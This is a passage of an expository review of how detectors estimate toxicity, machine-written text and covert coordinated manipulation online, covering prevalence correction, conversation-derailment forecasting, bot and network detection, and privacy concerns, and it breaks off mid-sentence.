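The ceiling exists because accounts differ in their habitual levels. A correlation of 0.05 means that these levels vary between accounts by √0.05 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.2 that separates manipulators from everyone else. More messages allow a detector to measure an account's habitual level more precisely, but they don't show whether that level is high because of manipulation or because the author is blunt. Comparing an account with its own past would help, unless the contractor created the account for the campaign.

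Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for dependent texts. It groups sentences by topic and allows sentences within a topic to resemble each other, but assumes that the topics are independent, so each new topic adds new evidence. A habit that runs through everything a person writes violates that assumption. Online accounts better fit Schnell's more cautious conclusion that extra text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but that the detector's error need not approach zero without further assumptions.

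Combining several detectors doesn't remove an error they share, either. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors of AI writing on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays on average, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have been expected to flag about three at most. The 18 essays had unusually predictable wording, which several early detectors treated as a sign of machine writing. Those detectors are now old, but newer ones could also agree because they share an error.

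Topic can shift scores for a whole community. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, trained a classifier to find political comments on Reddit, whose forums are called subreddits. A comment with a given score was much more likely to be political if it came from a political subreddit. The researchers therefore estimated separately, for political and other subreddits, how likely a comment with each score was to be political. Without this step, averaging over thousands of comments would have reduced random error but left the result biased.

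### One manipulator in a hundred accounts

Suppose pooling messages lets a detector catch 80 percent of manipulative accounts while flagging 5 percent of organic ones. A site has 10,000 accounts, and 1 percent of them are manipulative. The detector flags 80 of the 100 manipulative accounts and 495 of the 9,900 organic ones, so its precision is 80/575, or about 14 percent. If the site banned every flagged account, it would ban about six innocent users for each manipulator.

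To reach 50 percent precision on the 10,000 accounts without losing recall, the detector would have to flag only about 0.8 percent of organic accounts instead of 5 percent. In the example with δ = 0.2, this takes about 260 independent messages per account, compared with about 155 for the original error rates. If the messages have a correlation of 0.05, no number of them is enough, because even with unlimited messages, a detector that flags 5 percent of organic accounts would find only 23 percent of the manipulators.

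Bayes' rule shows why an AUC of 0.92 can still be weak evidence against one account. Each message has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its score if the author is a manipulator divided by the probability if the author is not. If the messages are independent, these ratios multiply. For an account with 100 messages whose average score is exactly typical of a manipulator, the product is about 7.4. This raises the odds that the account is manipulative from 1:99 to 7.4:99, a probability of about 7 percent. That might justify a closer look, for example at whether the account belongs to a network of similar accounts, but it would hardly justify a ban.

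### Estimating a share without naming anyone

A prevalence estimate can start from the share of messages that a detector flags, *q*. This share has two parts, the harmful messages that the detector catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If *p* is the true share of harmful messages, and specificity is the share of harmless messages left unflagged, then

*q* = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

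Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a flagged share of 8 percent means 0.03/0.75 = 4 percent of the messages are harmful. The flagged share is twice the true share because false alarms outnumber misses.

When harm is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the true specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the same 8 percent would give a prevalence of 2.7 percent, and at 0.92 it would give zero.

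Political scientists often care more about such shares than about single texts. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, object that computer scientists have mostly built methods to sort individual documents. A program that sorts messages more accurately can still produce a less accurate count. In 1,000 messages, a program with 30 misses and no false alarms makes fewer errors than one with 40 misses and 40 false alarms. But the first program's count is 30 too low, while the second's is exactly right because its errors cancel out.

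Hopkins and King estimate the proportion of documents in each category directly, without classifying each document first. A simplified version uses one word. Suppose that in texts people have already sorted, "savings" occurs in 30 percent of comments supporting the hospital's closure and 10 percent of the rest. If it occurs in 12 percent of a new collection, the supporters' share is (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 10 percent. This is the correction formula again, with the word in place of the flag. The actual method uses many combinations of words and finds the mix of categories that best reproduces their frequencies.

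The method requires that people in each category keep using words as they did in the sorted texts. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, acknowledge that direct estimation can be less accurate when the meaning of language changes or when the language in different categories is too similar to tell apart. Their improved version did substantially better across 73 datasets. It may still be inaccurate when a contractor copies real parents, because the two categories would then contain nearly the same words.

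Evasion breaks the correction in a similar way. Suppose 4 percent of messages are still harmful, but their authors have reworded them so that recall falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The detector now flags 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 6.4 percent. A researcher who assumes a recall of 0.80 would calculate 0.014/0.75, or about 1.9 percent. The harm would appear to have halved, and the site might wrongly credit its new moderation policy for the drop.

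Scoring more messages doesn't correct this error and only makes the wrong estimate of 6.4 percent more precise. The researcher would have to measure recall again on newly labelled messages, and with the correct value of 0.40 the formula returns to 4 percent. Annotators can label reworded insults because they still recognise them, but they can't identify the contractor's notes if each one reads like a real parent's. To estimate the prevalence of this kind of manipulation, the researcher therefore needs some other way to establish which accounts belong to the campaign.

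### What has to stay the same

Most studies of online debate label one sample and then apply what they learned to later weeks or other places. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, distinguish two assumptions that can justify this step. One is that the spread of scores among toxic comments stays the same, and so does the spread among harmless ones. The correction formula relies on a simple version of this assumption. The other is that a given score keeps the same meaning, so that if 30 percent of comments scoring 0.6 are toxic in one week, 30 percent are toxic in every week.

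Wu and Resnick tested what happens when a researcher chooses the wrong assumption. They simulated an early collection and a later one with a different share of positive items, keeping either the pattern or the meaning stable. They used one classifier that separated positive from negative items well and one that separated them poorly.

| What stayed stable | Classifier | True later share | Estimate assuming a stable pattern | Estimate assuming a stable meaning |
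|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Pattern | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Meaning | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Meaning | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one it could be off by more than 60 percentage points, while the strong classifier was never off by more than eight. A detector of subtle manipulation is likely to be weak, so the accuracy of its estimates would depend heavily on choosing the right assumption.

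They then used Perspective to estimate what share of comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 3,460 comments from August 2021. Adding up Perspective's raw scores as if they were probabilities gave estimates that were far too high on every platform. After calibration, the estimates were 12.9 percent for YouTube, 9.4 percent for Twitter and 7.8 percent for Reddit.

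The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than the size of the samples did. Towards the end of the year, Twitter was less toxic than Reddit under the assumption that the score pattern was stable, but more toxic under the assumption that the score meaning was stable. An unannounced change to Perspective in May 2022, which lowered many scores, helped Wu and Resnick choose between the two assumptions. Estimates based on a stable meaning, with a separate calibration for each version, stayed about the same after the change. Estimates based on a stable pattern dropped sharply, though nothing suggests that people became more polite that month.

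Wu and Resnick also connect the choice to cause and effect. A comment's words cause readers to see it as toxic, which favours but doesn't guarantee a stable meaning, whereas a disease causes its symptoms, which favours a stable pattern. Manipulation is closer to the disease case, because the operator's hidden aim exists before the words do. But operators, unlike diseases, can change their words when they learn what a detector looks for.

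Wu and Resnick advise against estimating prevalence with a classifier trained on other data unless people label at least some of the new data. For a single estimate of something fairly common, they recommend labelling a random sample without using a classifier. Even a correct estimate cannot show that covert manipulation changed people's opinions.

### Machine-written text in whole collections

Some researchers estimate how much of a body of writing comes from language models without accusing any author. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) explains the usual method, which Liang and colleagues developed. It starts with texts that people wrote and versions that a language model has rephrased, and counts how often each word occurs in both. These counts give each sentence *x* in a new collection a probability *P*(*x*) under human writing and *Q*(*x*) under machine writing. A program then finds the share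 α that makes the whole collection most probable, by maximising the sum over all sentences of

log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)]

Scoring many messages together doesn't require classifying each sentence. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) calls this more robust than judging texts one by one and cites earlier tests with a prediction error below 3.5 percent. *Beyond Via* (2026) extends the idea to several models and prompts at once, because each makes different words more common.

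Those tests could not show how the method behaves on writers whose style differs from the reference texts. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, checked this with scientific abstracts from 2021. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so the true share should have been about zero. They built their word counts from abstracts published in 2020 and versions rephrased by GPT-4o-mini. The word "notably", for instance, was about 60 times as likely to appear in the rephrased versions.

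Across groups of papers from different countries and fields, the estimated machine-written share in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 4.4 percent. It was below 1 percent in mathematics and physics but 17 percent in economics and management, and also in the arts, humanities and education. The groups averaged more than 2,000 abstracts each, so small samples cannot explain these differences. When Wu and Yao shuffled the country and field labels, the estimates clustered around 3.5 percent. The high estimate for economics apparently arose because economists' own writing already resembled ChatGPT's somewhat.

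Here the errors are correlated across a whole discipline. Papers in a field share a style, so adding more of them makes the wrong estimate more precise. Wu and Yao reduced the problem by building separate word counts for each country and field. The average remained between 4 and 5 percent, but the standard deviation between groups fell from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points. A town could similarly compare comments about its hospital with older comments from the same forum. A rise in the estimate might then justify investigating, though many sincere residents also use AI to write.

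### A rate with errors that nearly cancelled

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured hostility in Reddit's disputes about AI. It compared 21 polarised communities, which exist to oppose, defend or argue about AI, with four general ones. GPT-5.4-mini labelled about 336,000 posts using Perspective's definition of toxicity. Three researchers also labelled a sample from each group, so readers can see how the model's mistakes affected the totals.

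| | Polarised communities | General communities |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the human-labelled sample | 382 | 384 |
| Toxic according to people | 105 (27.5%) | 7 (1.8%) |
| Flagged by the model | 108 (28.3%) | 12 (3.1%) |
| Misses | 22 | 2 |
| False alarms | 25 | 7 |
| Flagged in the full collection | 30.0% | 4.4% |
| Full collection after correction | 29.9% | 3.7% |

In the polarised sample, the model made 47 mistakes, but the 22 misses and 25 false alarms almost cancelled, so its count of toxic posts was only three too high. This was partly luck, because with the model's recall of 0.79 and specificity of 0.91, the two kinds of error balance when about 30 percent of posts are toxic, which is close to the actual rate. If only 10 percent had been toxic, the same model would have flagged about 16 percent.

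In the general communities, where toxic posts are rare, the model flagged 12 posts as toxic, while people found seven. The correction therefore lowers the rate for the general communities but hardly changes it for the polarised ones. This raises the odds of a post being toxic in the polarised communities from 9.2 to 11.1 times those in the general communities. The corrected figure is very uncertain because the correction for the general communities depends on only seven toxic posts.

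The cancellation is useful to a researcher comparing communities, but a moderator who acted on the model's labels would still penalize the people who wrote the 25 harmless posts.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a very large number of posts can come from very few communities. One subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, contributed 94 percent of the 14,433 posts from four pro-AI subreddits. The model flagged 37.2 percent of that subreddit's posts, compared with 9.8 percent of posts in the other three combined. Across all four, the rate was 35.6 percent, compared with 29.1 percent in the anti-AI subreddits. When the researchers counted each subreddit once instead of each post, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant.

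## Retrospective studies of conversations and accounts

A retrospective study tests whether a detector, run on data a platform has already collected, would have found something that people later confirmed, such as a personal attack or a covert account. Because the researchers know how each case ended, they can count the detector's mistakes. They also choose which cases to include, which can make the task much easier than it would be on a live site.

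### Forecasting a personal attack

Some models estimate, while a conversation is still civil, whether it will end in a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task using discussions between Wikipedia editors. The researchers used Perspective to find conversations in which a comment scored at least 0.6 after all earlier comments had scored below 0.4. Three crowdworkers then read each candidate, and the researchers kept the 14 percent that all three thought ended in a personal attack. They paired each one with a conversation from the same discussion page that stayed civil, so that a model could not succeed just by learning which topics cause quarrels.

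This produced 1,270 conversations, or 635 pairs. For each pair, a model received only the opening comment and first reply of both conversations and had to predict which one would go wrong.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50.0% |
| Editors' experience and whether they were anonymous | 51.2% |
| Individual words | 56.7% |
| Perspective's scores | 60.5% |
| Politeness and type of opening | 61.6% |
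| Politeness, type of opening and Perspective's scores | 64.9% |
| Judgement of three volunteers, by majority (100 pairs) | 72.0% |

Direct questions and comments beginning with "you" were more common in conversations that later turned hostile, while thanks, greetings and hedges such as "it seems" were more common in those that stayed civil. These signals are weak, and even people misjudged more than a quarter of the pairs. The editors' experience was almost useless for prediction, so knowing more about the speakers would not have helped in this case.

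Using Perspective to find the candidates also limits the study, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If Perspective gave a subtle attack a low score, the conversation never became a candidate, so the models learned to forecast mainly attacks that a message-level classifier can recognise once they happen.

Later studies made the task more realistic by having the model update its forecast after every comment, without knowing when the conversation would end. The model raised an alert as soon as the estimated probability of an attack exceeded a threshold. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 conversations from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Half the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility.

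The most accurate model, Gemma 2 9B, classified 71.0 percent of the conversations correctly. It predicted 76.1 percent of the attacks, on average about four comments ahead, but also raised an alert in 34.2 percent of the civil conversations. If only one conversation in twenty turned hostile, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

The model also relied surprisingly little on earlier comments. When Tran and colleagues gave it only the latest comment at each step, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The earlier comments mattered more for recognising whether a dispute had calmed down. Without them, the model wrongly withdrew its warning in 14.7 percent of all conversations, compared with 6.6 percent when it had the full conversation.

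### Waiting for a dispute to cool

In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers read 84 Change My View conversations one comment at a time and decide when to warn of a coming attack. After some practice, the volunteers were right about 70 percent of the time, much like the best model. They raised false alarms in only 15.6 percent of the civil conversations, compared with the model's 36.2 percent on the same sample, but they foresaw only 55.6 percent of the attacks.

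On average, the volunteers raised alerts when the model estimated a 61 percent probability of an attack, while the model raised its own at 72 percent, so the volunteers were not simply more cautious. They seem to have held back when they expected the tension to pass.

Kim and colleagues tried to make the model wait in the same way. When the system is about to raise an alert, a language model writes ten possible next replies. If at least eight of them would bring the estimate back below the threshold, the system waits for the real reply.

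| System | Accuracy | Attacks foreseen | Civil conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 2 with simulated replies | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 with a stricter threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

The last row shows that a stricter threshold reduces false alarms just as much, so the only added benefit of simulating replies is that it foresees 1.6 percentage points more of the attacks. The comparison slightly favours the stricter threshold, because the researchers chose it using the test data, but the gain is still modest.

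Models also lose accuracy on forums they were not trained on. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) tested forecasts on discussions between programmers on GitHub. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision and would be 0.23 for guessing. A standard model scored 0.57 after training on GitHub and 0.42 after training on Wikipedia. A model that was also taught to recognise what each comment does, such as agreeing, criticising or complaining, scored 0.57 after training on Wikipedia. Small forums with few labelled conversations could benefit from this, but they would have to set their own thresholds, because models trained on GitHub and tested on Change My View did worse than guessing on a measure that depended on the old threshold.

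None of these systems looks for covert influence. In the hospital debate, the thirty courteous notes would probably not trigger a forecast by themselves, but an angry reply from a neighbour who suspected a trick might trigger one.

### Showing the previous comment

Moderators often need to know what a comment is answering, because a reply like "Great argument!" can be praise or sarcasm. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) measured how often this matters by giving the same 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The groups reached different verdicts on 13 comments, or 5.2 percent. Nine were judged toxic only with context, and four only without it.

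In a larger experiment, crowdworkers labelled 10,000 comments with context and another 10,000 without. They considered 1.5 percent of the comments with context toxic, compared with 0.6 percent of those without. But Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on these comments and found no evidence that including the previous comment improved the results.

Context can also make comments seem less toxic. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), most of the labels that changed with context went from toxic to non-toxic, because the surrounding conversation was friendly or neutral. Since context can change labels in either direction, a site cannot correct for missing context by raising or lowering all its toxicity scores.

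Classifiers gain little from context partly because it affects so few comments. If context changes 5 percent of the labels, a model can gain at most about five points of accuracy from it, and the extra text may confuse the model on the other 95 percent. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) tested Perspective with and without the previous comment and concluded that a benefit may be visible only among posts whose meaning depends strongly on context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* lists studies in which adding comments, article titles or usernames raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which context had no effect or made the results worse.

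The newest experiment, from November 2026, again found that including the comment being answered made almost no difference. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained four models on 7,388 English and Danish replies, with and without that comment. With it, the best model's average F1 rose from 81.6 to 82.0 percent, while another model lost two points. The models also had to judge whether a reply agreed with the comment, which should be hard without seeing it. The best model's F1 on this task still rose only from 0.71 to 0.72, apparently because the wording of many replies is enough to show their stance.

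Those were fairly small models, but larger language models can also misuse context. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared human labels on 1.25 million news comments with the verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5. Among comments that most raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51 percent of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent, respectively.

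This bias can distort a study of whole conversations. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, whereas it fell by 0.12 points according to the human labels. Replacing "you" with third-person words in a sample removed about two thirds of the distortion.

Showing Haiku the previous comment increased the distortion among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. It had the opposite effect on human raters. Those who saw the previous comment considered 1.2 percent of a set of replies toxic, compared with 7.2 percent for those who had not seen it. Addressing someone directly can be an early sign of a quarrel, as the Wikipedia study found, but a comment that does so is not necessarily hostile.

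### From an account's history to a bot score

An account detector first turns each account into a list of numbers, called features. Some come from the profile, such as the ratio of followers to accounts followed. Others describe how often the account posts, how long it pauses, and what vocabulary, links and hashtags it uses. Botometer-v4, a well-known detector for Twitter, uses more than 1,000 features. Researchers then train a classifier on the features of accounts that people have labelled as automated or human.

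Bots are automated accounts, and they are not always manipulative. A news organisation may use one to post its headlines. Manipulation also doesn't require a bot, since the contractor in the hospital debate could type every note by hand. Bots have also become harder to recognise because language models can write varied posts for them. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2019 to 2024, cites a detection accuracy above 98 percent in one controlled setting, and in another, AI-assisted bots that escaped detection up to 29.6 percent of the time.

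### Behaviour change as a signal

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne et al., March 2026) tested whether changes in an account's habits could reveal manipulation. An operator may buy an old account and use it for something new, or alter its routine to escape detection. An account run by a rigid program may hardly change its behavior at all.

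The method encodes an account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and dots for long pauses. A parallel string records whether each post contains text, links, hashtags, images or mentions. The program cuts both strings into segments, for instance at every pause longer than an hour, and compares each segment with either the previous one or all earlier ones.

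One way to compare two segments, *a* and *b*, is to compress them as one would compress a computer file. If *C* is the length after compression, and *ab* is the two segments joined together, the distance is

[*C*(*ab*) − min(*C*(*a*), *C*(*b*))] / max(*C*(*a*), *C*(*b*))

If *b* repeats *a*, the joined string compresses to little more than the compressed size of *a* alone, and the distance is close to 0. If the segments have nothing in common, the distance is close to 1. The program sorts an account's distances into ten bins for actions and ten for content, and the 20 counts are the account's features. It then classifies the account based on the labelled accounts with the most similar features.

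For bot detection, the team used 14 existing Twitter collections with 32,056 bots and 42,773 human accounts. Each account had at least 20 posts, and the program read up to 300 of its most recent ones. The researchers divided the accounts into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The best version reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for Botometer-v4. Most human accounts changed moderately from one segment to the next. Bots in some collections barely changed, while those in others changed sharply.

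The team also tested the method on 32 covert campaigns on Twitter. For each campaign, they added an equal number of control accounts that had discussed similar topics in the same period. They classified one account at a time, using all the others as labelled examples. In a further test, they used 1,140 bots from a network that wrote its posts with ChatGPT and 1,140 human accounts. The table compares the method's F1 with that of three methods that look for accounts that behave alike.

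| Method | Average over 32 campaigns | ChatGPT bot network |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Posting at the same times | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Sharing the same hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Reposting the same posts | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The results for single campaigns ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. Accounts within a campaign changed in similar ways, but the changes differed between campaigns. A model trained on one campaign may therefore fail to detect another.

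### Why the accuracy can mislead

The 20 features contain some information about manipulation, but the published figures probably overstate how well they would work on a live site. In the bot test, many of the 14 collections contain only bots or only humans. These collections hold 63 percent of the accounts, and a classifier can label those accounts correctly by recognising which collection they came from. Nearly half of the human accounts come from a single collection of celebrities, whose habits may differ from those of ordinary people. Random splitting makes the problem worse because it puts accounts from the same collection into both the training and test data. Botometer-v4's 0.92 comes from the same collections, so it has the same weakness.

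A harder test would split the data by date, training the classifier on older accounts and testing it on accounts that appeared later, which is the situation a site is in. Testing one account at a time is easier because the classifier already has labelled examples from the same campaign. If the hospital forum had caught twenty of the contractor's accounts, this method might help it find the other ten, but the study does not show that it could have found the first.

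The control accounts may also have been too easy to distinguish from the campaign accounts. Ariyarathne and colleagues mention that most control accounts did not post consistently in the weeks when the campaign accounts were active. An account with only two distances can fill at most two of its ten bins, so the classifier may partly have learned to separate busy accounts from quiet ones. In the ChatGPT test, the human accounts came from collections dated 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. If their posts also date from before ChatGPT, a method that compares posting times could score 0.99 without detecting any suspicious behaviour.

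Using equal numbers of campaign and control accounts makes the results look even better than they would on a real site. The average precision and recall imply that the method flagged roughly 11 percent of the controls. At that rate, if campaign accounts made up 1 percent of a site, only about one in thirteen flagged accounts would belong to a campaign.

The advantage over the other methods is also hard to interpret. When half the accounts belong to the campaign, a program that flags every account has an F1 of 0.67 for the campaign accounts, which is higher than the average F1 of two of the three competing methods. The researchers also tried several settings for their own method and reported the best result without testing that setting on new accounts.

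Labels are a deeper problem, because they cover only the campaigns that Twitter found. A detector trained on them learns to recognize what Twitter could already catch. If Twitter missed a more careful operation, its accounts are missing from the data or may even be among the controls, where a correct detection would count as a false alarm.

A more demanding comparison group would be sincere people who look suspicious. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases, including civil society groups that draw attention to an issue at the same moment and people who open second accounts for parody. For the hospital debate, the right controls would be real parents who joined the forum because of the closure and post about nothing else. Telling them apart from the contractor's accounts is much harder than telling celebrities from bots.

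### Privacy and wrongful suspicion

The main objection to scoring accounts is that it requires monitoring people's activity over months, whereas a message-level classifier needs only one comment. Xiong and colleagues warn that language models can combine scattered posts to infer where people live, their habits or their health. The histories a site collects to find manipulators could reveal the same things about its other users.

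Account scores can also cast suspicion on people for ordinary changes in their lives. Someone who falls ill may stop posting holiday photographs and start writing about hospitals at night. A detector that uses an account's contacts may flag someone because of who their friends are. Malkamäki and colleagues note that even hiding one's identity can be legitimate, for example under a totalitarian regime, and they distinguish anonymous authors from those who pretend to be somebody else. They advise against relying on a single indicator, and would combine evidence about the content, the accounts, their coordination and whether they disclose what they are doing.

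Collecting less data is a partial answer. The behaviour-change method does not use the topics people write about, so a new interest would not raise suspicion unless the person's posting habits also changed. It uses 20 numbers instead of Botometer's 1,000 or more, and its F1 score is 0.06 lower. A site could calculate these numbers and then delete the person's history, though it would still have to read that history first.

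Human review is another safeguard. Tran and colleagues say that forecasting models should support human judgement and not act alone. A reviewer could notice that a newcomer flagged as suspicious is a well-known local nurse. But reviewers also make mistakes, and to review cases properly they may need to see more private information than the program used.

Tran and colleagues also want sites to inform users in advance, and again when a forecast affects them. Without notice, people cannot appeal. Even with notice, an appeal is harder than one over a single message, which its author can explain. A user cannot easily answer a charge that the pauses between their posts resemble those of a covert campaign. A site could explain the score in more detail, but this would also help operators of such campaigns avoid detection.

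The safest option is to limit how a score is used. ConvoWizard, a tool based on conversation forecasts, shows writers whether their discussion is becoming tense and whether their draft might make it worse. A false alarm there only makes the writer stop and think for a moment. Investigators could similarly use an account score to choose which accounts to look at first, but current evidence does not justify suspending anyone because of it.

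## Retrospective studies of groups of accounts acting together

The contractor's thirty accounts in the hospital debate may stand out only as a group. Researchers look for such groups by building coordination networks from data platforms have already collected.

### From shared traces to clusters

The method begins with a trace, which is any recorded action that two accounts can have in common, such as posting the same link, using the same hashtags, reposting the same message, posting nearly identical text or posting at the same time. The analyst counts how often each account left each trace.

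Suppose the hospital forum has 1,000 accounts and the trace is a shared link. Anna and Ben are two of the contractor's accounts, while Cara and Dan are neighbours who oppose the closure. The analyst doesn't know this and sees only the counts.

| | Newspaper article | Petition against the closure | Consultant's blog | Savings chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
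| Cara | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounts that shared it | 400 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 3.26 | 5.53 | 5.53 |

Hundreds of people shared the newspaper article, so sharing it is weak evidence that any two of them are acting together. The analyst therefore multiplies each count by a weight that is smaller for popular links. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the link.

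Each account is now a row of weighted counts. The usual measure of similarity between two rows, *x* and *y*, is the cosine:

Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² × Σ*y*²)

The cosine is 0 if two accounts share no link and 1 if they use the same links in the same proportions. Anna's row is (3.76, 0, 5.53, 5.53) and Ben's is (2.51, 0, 5.53, 5.53), so their cosine is 0.99.

| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
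|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Cara and Dan | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Anna and Cara | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Anna and Dan | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Ben and Dan | 0.73 | 0.19 |

All four accounts shared the newspaper article, so they look alike until the weights are applied, after which only two pairs stand out. The analyst keeps the connections above a cutoff, here 0.9, and then extracts clusters, which can be defined as sets of accounts joined by an unbroken chain of connections. This puts Anna and Ben in one cluster and Cara and Dan in another, but the calculation doesn't distinguish the contractor's accounts from the neighbours'.

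### Five traces on Twitter

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) generalized this procedure and tried it on five Twitter datasets.

| Trace | Data | Connections kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usernames that pass between accounts | 54 million records from a bot-checking service | All | 7,879 accounts, some of them hijacking other people's names |
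| Same or similar images | Hong Kong protests, 2,945 accounts | Top 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
| Five or more hashtags in the same order on the same day | American midterm elections of 2018 | All | 1,809 accounts |
| Same reposts | Debate about the White Helmets, a volunteer group in Syria, 11,669 accounts | Top 0.5% | One cluster supporting the group and one attacking it |
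| Posts in the same half-hours | Cryptocurrencies, 887,239 accounts | Top 0.5% | Accounts talking up particular coins, along with spam and advertising |

Nobody had a list of the true campaigns, so the researchers checked accounts in the suspicious clusters by hand for three of the collections. This estimates precision but not recall. Precision was high for reposts. It was low for cryptocurrencies because many of the clusters, though coordinated, had nothing to do with that subject.

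In two of the three collections where the team could check, most of the coordinated accounts had bot scores typical of humans, so a search for bots would have missed them.

### Campaigns made of acceptable messages

The largest hashtag cluster on one day in October 2018 had 404 accounts, and over a longer period it grew to 1,175. The accounts were using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on their behalf to call for stricter gun laws whenever someone died from gun violence. The app varied its wording, so a search for identical text could have missed the campaign, but the hashtags still came in the same order. One of the smallest clusters was a pair of accounts promoting a list of candidates endorsed by an animal-welfare organisation.

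A call for gun control and a list of endorsements are permissible messages, so a toxicity classifier should let them through. Network analysis detects them from what the accounts have in common rather than from the content of each message, which is its main advantage over a toxicity score. But the app's users may well have meant everything it posted for them, so a hidden connection between accounts does not prove deception.

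### Operations that Twitter had already identified

In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) could measure both missed accounts and false alarms because Twitter had published the accounts it attributed to state-backed operations. They used 49 million tweets from operations linked to China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia, and Venezuela. For comparison, they added accounts that had used the same hashtags in the same periods.

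They first kept only the strongest connections, as earlier studies had done, and then tuned the settings to the known answers.

| Trace | AUC with earlier settings | AUC with tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Same reposts | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Same hashtag sequences | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Very fast reposts of the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Even the tuned results are modest, and they are worst for similar text. In a comment section where people rarely post links or hashtags, similar text may be the only sign of coordination in what accounts post.

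The team did better by checking whether an account resembled many others, even weakly, than by checking whether it strongly resembled one. They used eigenvector centrality, which scores each account in proportion to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so an account ranks high if it has many well-connected neighbours. Keeping only central accounts raised precision by 0.42 on average, with about the same recall.

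Combining the traces also helped, because operations differ in their habits. The network of shared links included 94 percent of the accounts in the Russian operations but only 44 percent of those in the Cuban one. A combined network, which connected two accounts if they shared any of the five traces, included 97 percent of the accounts in each. Centrality in this network gave an average AUC of 0.83. A classifier trained on accounts' positions in the network reached 0.94, with a precision of 0.96, but its training data included labelled accounts from the same operations.

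As in the behaviour-change study, the comparison accounts may have had too few tweets for a fair comparison. The researchers had full histories for the operation accounts but at most 100 tweets for each comparison account. The Cuban data had about 9,500 tweets per operation account and 47 per comparison account. An account with 200 times as many tweets will have more in common with other accounts, whether or not it belongs to an operation.

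### Resemblance by chance

Silva and colleagues tackle this problem by estimating how similar two accounts would be if they had chosen their links, hashtags or reposts at random. Their reference model keeps each account's activity and each item's popularity but shuffles who used what. From 100,000 random draws for a given pair of activity levels, they calculate

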